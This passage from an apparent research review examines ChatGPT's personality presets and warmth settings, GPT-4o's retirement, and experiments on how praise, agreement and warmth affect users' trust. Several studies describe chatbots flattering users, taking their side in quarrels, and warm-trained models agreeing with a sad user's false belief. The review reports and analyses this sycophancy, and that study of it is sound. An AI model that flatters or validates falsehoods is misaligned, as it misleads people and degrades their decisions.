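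The reversals could mean that OpenAI kept overshooting a tone that most people would like, or that no such tone exists and each change pleased some users and displeased others. OpenAI could show which is right by publishing how satisfaction changed among people who had previously asked for more warmth and among those who had asked for less, but its release notes only describe each change as an improvement.

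The October change to the spoken voice is unusual because it addresses repetition. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether users find the varied phrases less tiresome. OpenAI also brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats that month, and its *ChatGPT release notes* emphasised that the model could answer with diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements. The October notes list no change to the tone of written replies, although a new model may well write differently.

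### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. When it announced the decision, OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored the model for some paying users, who wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said it had since made newer models warmer, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

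The 0.1% figure is one of the few usage figures that OpenAI has published on the subject, but it may understate how many people cared. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* quotes PCMag's reminder that people with free accounts could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 could choose it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the choice. Some people who preferred GPT-4o may also have used a newer model because it was better at their work.

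OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and even 0.1% of them would be half a million people, enough for another visible protest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were again "revolting", partly over the newer model's colder personality.

### Presets and settings for warmth

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities, because one default could not suit everyone. Early choices included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky among those added with GPT-5.1.

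These presets change how ChatGPT talks to the user, but not its abilities or safety rules. They are also not meant to affect the work a user requests, so someone who chooses Quirky should still get a sober cover letter. OpenAI's guide gives sample replies from different presets to the same two requests. One is for a maze game in Pygame, a set of tools for writing games, and the other comes from someone waiting for an answer to a message.

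| Preset | Opening of the reply about the maze | Opening of the reply to "Am I overthinking this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Default | "Here’s a minimal example of a simple maze" | "It’s totally normal to start spiraling a bit" |
| Efficient | No introduction | "You are assuming intent from silence." |
| Friendly | "Here’s a small, bare-bones Pygame maze" | "Probably. But that’s not a moral failing" |
| Candid | "Nice, let’s build one." | "Probably, yeah—and that’s not a criticism, it’s human." |
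| Quirky | "Nice, Pygame time" | "Your brain is probably doing that thing" |

The Efficient preset comes closest to a reply without the assistant voice. It suits the maze, but many people would find its answer to the worried user harsh. This fits the earlier evidence that the best tone depends on the task, but a preset applies to every chat until the user changes it.

OpenAI describes its default voice, which users get unless they change the settings, as "clear and neutral", but its sample replies are chattier. When a user asks for a text adventure set in space, the default reply opens with "Nice—one-file space romp coming right up" and a rocket emoji, and ends by offering to add more.

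In December 2025, OpenAI added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Each can be set to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, based on a weekend of use, reports that the settings took effect at once and could make ChatGPT sound like someone from human resources or "an overly-dramatic friend".

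OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* specifies that less warm and less enthusiastic replies should keep the same length and completeness. Its two examples of job interview advice, one warm and one cool, each have 26 words. The warm one uses ten of them for "You've got this. A little prep goes a long way", while the cool one also recommends researching the company and confirming the arrangements. A user might therefore prefer the cool version for its extra advice rather than its tone.

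None of the four settings controls hedges, repeated phrases or closing offers. A user who dislikes padding would do better with the Efficient preset, and one who wants frank criticism with Candid. For anything else, users have to write their own instruction.

OpenAI does not say how many people use these options. The nearest evidence is about the menu for choosing a model. Before GPT-5, people who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, had to select one themselves. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically. With that change, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users rose from 7% to 24%, according to figures from Altman quoted by Willison (2025). If people are as slow to change the tone as they were to change the model, most will keep hearing the default voice. Its wide use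 would then be very weak evidence that people like it, because those who dislike it may not know they can change it.

### Does an instruction last through a long chat?

When Eastwood told ChatGPT to stop being servile, it became more so, which shows that an instruction about tone can fail immediately. No published test of ChatGPT's settings seems to have measured whether an instruction that works at first still works after 50 or 100 replies.

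OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the settings for warmth and enthusiasm in current and new chats. Saved memories and instructions given during a conversation can weaken or override a preset. Someone who chose the Efficient preset months ago and later told ChatGPT to be encouraging about their novel could therefore get a mixture of the two.

Even if an instruction to avoid phrases like "Great question!" worked in 98% of replies, it would seem to fail in a long chat. The chance of getting through 50 replies without a lapse would be 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. Most users would therefore see the phrase at least once, and might conclude that ChatGPT had ignored them even if the other 49 replies followed the instruction.

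A lapse into praise could also make further lapses more likely, because a chat model's next reply depends partly on its earlier ones. For the same reason, twenty plain replies may make the next one more likely to be plain. Researchers could test this by running the same long conversations with and without an instruction to drop the praise, and counting the compliments in the 1st, 10th, 50th and 100th replies. Repeating the instruction halfway through some of the conversations would show whether a reminder helps.

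## Does a different voice change trust, or only liking?

A different voice often changes how much people like an assistant. It has a smaller effect on how much they say they trust it, and that effect depends partly on whether the assistant also agrees with them. Researchers know least about how voice affects reliance, because almost every trial that varied the voice asked people for their opinions and did not observe what they did with the assistant's answers.

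### Praise and agreement in a chat about driverless cars

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied praise and agreement separately. They had 224 American adults each discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. They chose this subject because opinion in a pretest was fairly evenly divided, with 45% of people positive and 40% negative.

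All four versions opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's view. Two then took the participant's side, following instructions to "emphasize benefits only and downplay concerns" for a supporter and to do the reverse for a sceptic. The other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one version praised the participant with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other avoided praise and emotion.

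Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales about three outcomes. Cognitive trust was the belief that the chatbot was reliable, informed and expert. Affective trust was an emotional bond, such as feeling that the chatbot would respond caringly. Intention to use covered whether they would keep using the chatbot and recommend it.

Praise gave people a stronger sense of social presence, or human contact, which averaged 4.10 with praise and 3.56 without (*F*(1, 217) = 6.44, *p* = .01). People who felt more social presence also trusted the chatbot more. Sun and Wang estimated how much trust praise adds by this route, which statisticians call an indirect effect:

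$$\text{indirect effect}=a\times b$$

*a* is how much praise raises social presence, and *b* is how much trust rises with each extra point of social presence when the voice stays the same. For cognitive trust, *a* was about 0.54 and the indirect effect (*a* × *b*) was 0.16, so *b* was about 0.3. Researchers assigned the praise at random but not the sense of presence, so some people may have felt more presence because they already trusted the chatbot.

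Participants felt less resistance, meaning irritation and a wish to find flaws, when the chatbot took their side (2.09) than when it stayed balanced (2.75; *F*(1, 217) = 8.61, *p* = .004). But taking their side had no reliable overall effect on how authentic the chatbot seemed, because the effect depended on its tone.

| Average perceived authenticity (1–7) | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot stayed balanced |
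|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement lowered authenticity by 0.48 points when the chatbot also praised people and raised it by 0.38 when the tone was neutral. These two changes differed statistically significantly (*F*(1, 217) = 4.58, *p* = .033), but judging by the published standard errors, either change alone could be due to chance. Sun and Wang think that adding praise to agreement makes people suspect a motive, as research on persuasion knowledge would predict.

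The next table gives the indirect effects on trust, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the effect could be due to chance.

| Route | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, through social presence | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.50) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.36) |
| Agreement, through lower resistance | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.42) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.28) |
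| Agreement, through authenticity: effect with praise minus effect with neutral tone | −0.16 (−0.37 to −0.01) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.05) | −0.12 (−0.24 to −0.05) |

Sun and Wang conclude that agreement reduces trust when it comes with praise and increases it when the tone is neutral. The effects through authenticity are in those directions but very small. Judging from the figures, agreement lowered cognitive trust by about 0.09 points when it came with praise and raised it by about 0.07 when the tone was neutral. Agreement also seems to have raised trust by about 0.25 points by reducing resistance. We can't simply add these estimates because they come from separate analyses, but the chatbot that both praised and agreed may not have lost any trust overall.

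The same data are also relevant to whether the assistant voice annoys people. Sun and Wang measured resistance by asking participants how "irritated" and "annoyed" they felt, and praise made no reliable difference to it (*p* = .115). Six minutes may be too short for praise to become irritating. The test of praise may also have been weak, because participants in the main experiment rated the praising versions only 0.16 points more complimentary and friendly than the neutral ones, compared with 0.70 in a pretest. Sun and Wang report the smaller gap as significant, but judging by their standard errors, it could be chance.

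The written comments were less ambiguous. Twenty-six people who got both praise and agreement, probably almost half of that group, expressed scepticism. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man" and found it "VERY disingenuous". A participant whose neutral chatbot had agreed with him did not think it was programmed to agree, because "I think I was making good points". The praise may have made people suspicious of agreement that they would otherwise have mistaken for an honest judgement.

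### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side in a quarrel. The final version reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. All three creators of HumT were on the research team.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the first experiment, with 804 people, the reply's tone was also either warm and casual or neutral and machine-like. In the second, with 801 people, the tone was always neutral, and some participants were told that an AI had written the reply, others that a human had.

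In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with GPT-4o. The model had instructions to treat their behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were when the chatbot took the person's side. Performance trust is belief in a system's ability, and moral trust is belief in its integrity.

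| Rating | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

The chatbot's support changed people's opinion of themselves much more than their opinion of the chatbot, so most of its effect does not appear in the trust ratings.

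Tone made little difference. Warm replies were no better than neutral ones at convincing people they were in the right, and warmth had no reliable effect on rated quality, performance trust or likelihood of returning. Moral trust was the exception. Agreement raised it less when the reply was warm (an interaction of −0.57 points, only just statistically significant). If the neutral tone was the baseline in this analysis, agreement raised moral trust by about 0.61 points in neutral replies and by almost nothing in warm ones.

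The researchers had no neutral condition, because participants often took a noncommittal reply as approval. The chatbot always either supported people or told them they had behaved badly. The higher ratings could therefore mean that people rewarded support, punished criticism, or both.

### Can both results be true?

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that people respond well to agreement in a neutral tone. Both also found signs that friendliness reduces the benefit of agreement, one in perceived authenticity and the other in moral trust. They seem to disagree only about a chatbot that is both friendly and agreeable, and even there, Sun and Wang's figures are compatible with a small overall gain in trust.

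Flattery was easier to notice in the chat about cars, where the chatbot began with a balanced view, then adopted the participant's opinion and told them how right they were. In the advice experiments, the chatbot took a side without first expressing a different view, and its warm replies were friendly but not necessarily full of compliments. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This pattern also fits the Social Sycophancy Scale, on which obsequiousness was associated with distrust but uncritical agreement was not.

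People also had more at stake in a quarrel with a friend or relative than in a discussion of driverless cars. Someone who feels guilty has a reason to believe a chatbot that says they did nothing wrong. Someone with a mild opinion about driverless cars gains little from agreement and may pay more attention to the chatbot's manner. They might also find it more useful to hear the other side. Thirteen of Sun and Wang's participants said they appreciated a chatbot that acknowledged their view but challenged it.

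The two studies also compared agreement with different alternatives. A chatbot that lists the advantages and disadvantages of driverless cars is much easier to like than one that calls your behaviour unjustified, so agreement would look more attractive beside the criticism even if people valued it equally in both studies.

Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most. Visible flattery is the best-supported explanation, because each study varied the tone within a single topic and found that a friendly tone helped less when the chatbot agreed with the user.

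### Saying "I" and speaking aloud

Smaller changes to the voice can affect how accurate an answer seems without changing overall trust. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions to a simulated language model. Everyone got the same answers, except that they began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half of the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud.

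Speech made the system seem slightly more human, by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25, and made the answers seem more accurate. But it did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere.

Using "I" did not make the system seem more human or more trustworthy overall. It made answers about medicines seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggested an expert in the answers about medicines and a personal opinion in those about careers. Participants may have stopped noticing the word, since each of the 20 answers used it only once, in the same opening phrase. That makes the experiment a poor test of an assistant that talks about itself throughout a conversation.

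*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,530 adults from four generations. According to Google Research, speech again made the system seem more human and more accurate, regardless of the participants' generation, while the system's use of "I" again had no general effect.

In the 2024 experiment, people who rated the system as more human also trusted it more, but changing the pronoun affected neither rating. A developer therefore can't use a correlation between human likeness and trust to predict the effect of changing the wording. Some people may give higher ratings on every question.

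*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions. Warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone is thinking) predicted both trust and how useful people found the model. Competence also predicted both, so a friendly manner is only one of the things that trust depends on.

### Three styles for the same bad news

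*It seemed like an annoying woman* (Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues, 2021) tested language style more directly, in a chatbot that answered questions about exam registration. In the study, 127 Americans recruited online pretended to be students, and each talked to one of three versions that all gave the same information. The table shows how each version began its reply to a student who had missed a deadline, and how its ratings on five-point scales compared with those of the impersonal version.

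| Style | Beginning of the reply | Human likeness | Likeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | "Belated registrations are not accepted" | | |
| Empathetic | "I'm really sorry" | +0.94 | +0.74 |
| Matter-of-fact | "You have to pay attention to registration deadlines!" | +0.77 | +0.08 |

The empathetic and matter-of-fact chatbots seemed about equally human, but only the empathetic one was more likeable than the impersonal version. Seven people complained that the matter-of-fact chatbot was rude or harsh, and one called it "curt and sort of accusatory". People can therefore dislike a human-sounding voice for an ordinary human fault such as rudeness, and the uncanny valley isn't needed to explain it.

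Participants also rated the chatbot's use or avoidance of "I" on scales that included one from "eerie" to "natural". The empathetic version, which used "I" most, got the highest ratings. The difference was not statistically significant after Vanderlyn and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but the ratings do not support the idea that referring to itself makes a polite machine eerie.

The study is good evidence about liking, but it can't show whether liking led to trust. The questionnaire included the statements "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", but the published results omit the answers. The test also somewhat favored the empathetic style, because an apology suits bad news better than a routine question, such as one about eggs.

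### What did people do?

None of these trials measured whether people followed the chatbot's right answers and rejected its wrong ones. The table shows what the researchers asked people about and what they saw people do after reading the chatbot's messages or talking to it.

| Trial | What varied | Questions | Behaviour observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Wang | Praise and agreement | Trust, intention to use, opinion of driverless cars | None |
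| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, imagined conflicts | Agreement, tone, supposed author | Quality, trust, likelihood of returning, willingness to make amends | Apologies in a letter |
| The same study, own conflicts | Agreement | The same | None |
| Cohn and colleagues, 2024 | "I" and speech | Trust, accuracy, risk, plans to check answers | None |
| Vanderlyn and colleagues | Language style | Liking, mood, satisfaction, trust | None |

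The letters come closest to measuring behaviour. Participants who had imagined being in a conflict wrote to the other person. Of those whose chatbot had criticised them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had supported them. The difference is large, but nobody received the letters, and apologising is easier when the quarrel is imaginary. The researchers also treated this analysis as exploratory.

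People who say they intend to use a chatbot again are only predicting that they will. Someone who has just had a pleasant chat can easily say this, especially when it commits them to nothing. Company data on repeat visits would be better evidence, although people also go back to an assistant they dislike if it does what they need.

People can also say they trust a source less and still let it change their minds. Participants in the advice experiments reported moral trust 1.09 points higher when they believed a human had written the reply than when they believed an AI had. But their belief about the author had no reliable effect on how much the reply changed their view of the conflict. A voice that lowers trust ratings may therefore not make people more careful.

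The opinions of Sun and Wang's participants about driverless cars did not reliably change, and most moved by no more than one point on the scale. Among people who started with a clear opinion, 72.9% of those who used the neutral, agreeable chatbot kept or strengthened that opinion, compared with 57.1% of those who used the neutral, balanced one. This could mean that unobtrusive agreement entrenches opinions, but Sun and Wang treat the pattern as exploratory, and the average change was slightly larger with the balanced chatbots.

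### Warmer models made more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that changing a chatbot's voice may also change the quality of its answers, which all the trials so far treat as fixed. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

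The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the final version of the study, gives these increases:

| Questions | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
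| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. It rose to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so training had not damaged their abilities in general. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but this accounted for very little of the increase. The final version of the study also describes three models trained on cold rewrites of the same replies. These did about as well as the originals, and sometimes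 better, which suggests that warmth caused the problem rather than retraining in general.

System prompts telling a model to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. However, Ibrahim and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's own warmth setting, and a company can train for warmth and accuracy together.

One possible cause is that people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they want to be kind. A model that learns to write like a kind person may learn this habit too, even if its training examples contain no false statements. If so, training on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly might prevent it. The experiment shows that warmth can make answers less reliable, but it included no users, so it doesn't show whether people notice.

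### When more trust makes things worse

An increase in trust is good only if it leads people to accept more right answers without accepting too many wrong ones. Suppose people ask an assistant yes-or-no questions, and whenever they reject its answer, they choose the other one. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *f*<sub>R</sub> the share of right answers that people follow and *f*<sub>W</sub> the share of wrong answers that they follow, the share of correct decisions is

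$$C=a f_R+(1-a)(1-f_W)$$

The table applies this to 100 questions. The reliance rates are invented, but the extra errors in the last row match the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

| Assistant | Right answers | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voice | 80 | 68 (85%) | 10 (50%) | 78 |
| Warm voice, same answers | 80 | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 80 |
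| Warm voice, more errors | 72.6 | 65.3 (90%) | 16.4 (60%) | 76.3 |

If the answers stay the same, people make two more correct decisions with the warm voice, because they follow the assistant more often and it is usually right. If the warmth also makes the answers less accurate, people make fewer correct decisions than with the plain voice and follow about 16 wrong answers instead of 10.

Even the middle row might be worse than the first overall. It has more correct decisions, but also two more cases in which someone acted on bad advice. Two more mistakes hardly matter when the advice is about boiling eggs. When it is about medicines, the harm from them could outweigh the benefit of people following four right answers they would otherwise have ignored. But as Cohn and colleagues point out, a voice that people trust could help patients keep to a treatment plan, provided the advice is sound.

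A plainer voice could therefore be less popular and still serve people better, as first-person hedges did in the experiment on medical questions. No trial has yet shown this for reducing praise or warmth. End-of-chat ratings would be unlikely to show the benefit, because people who have just received pleasant but wrong advice usually don't know yet that it is wrong.
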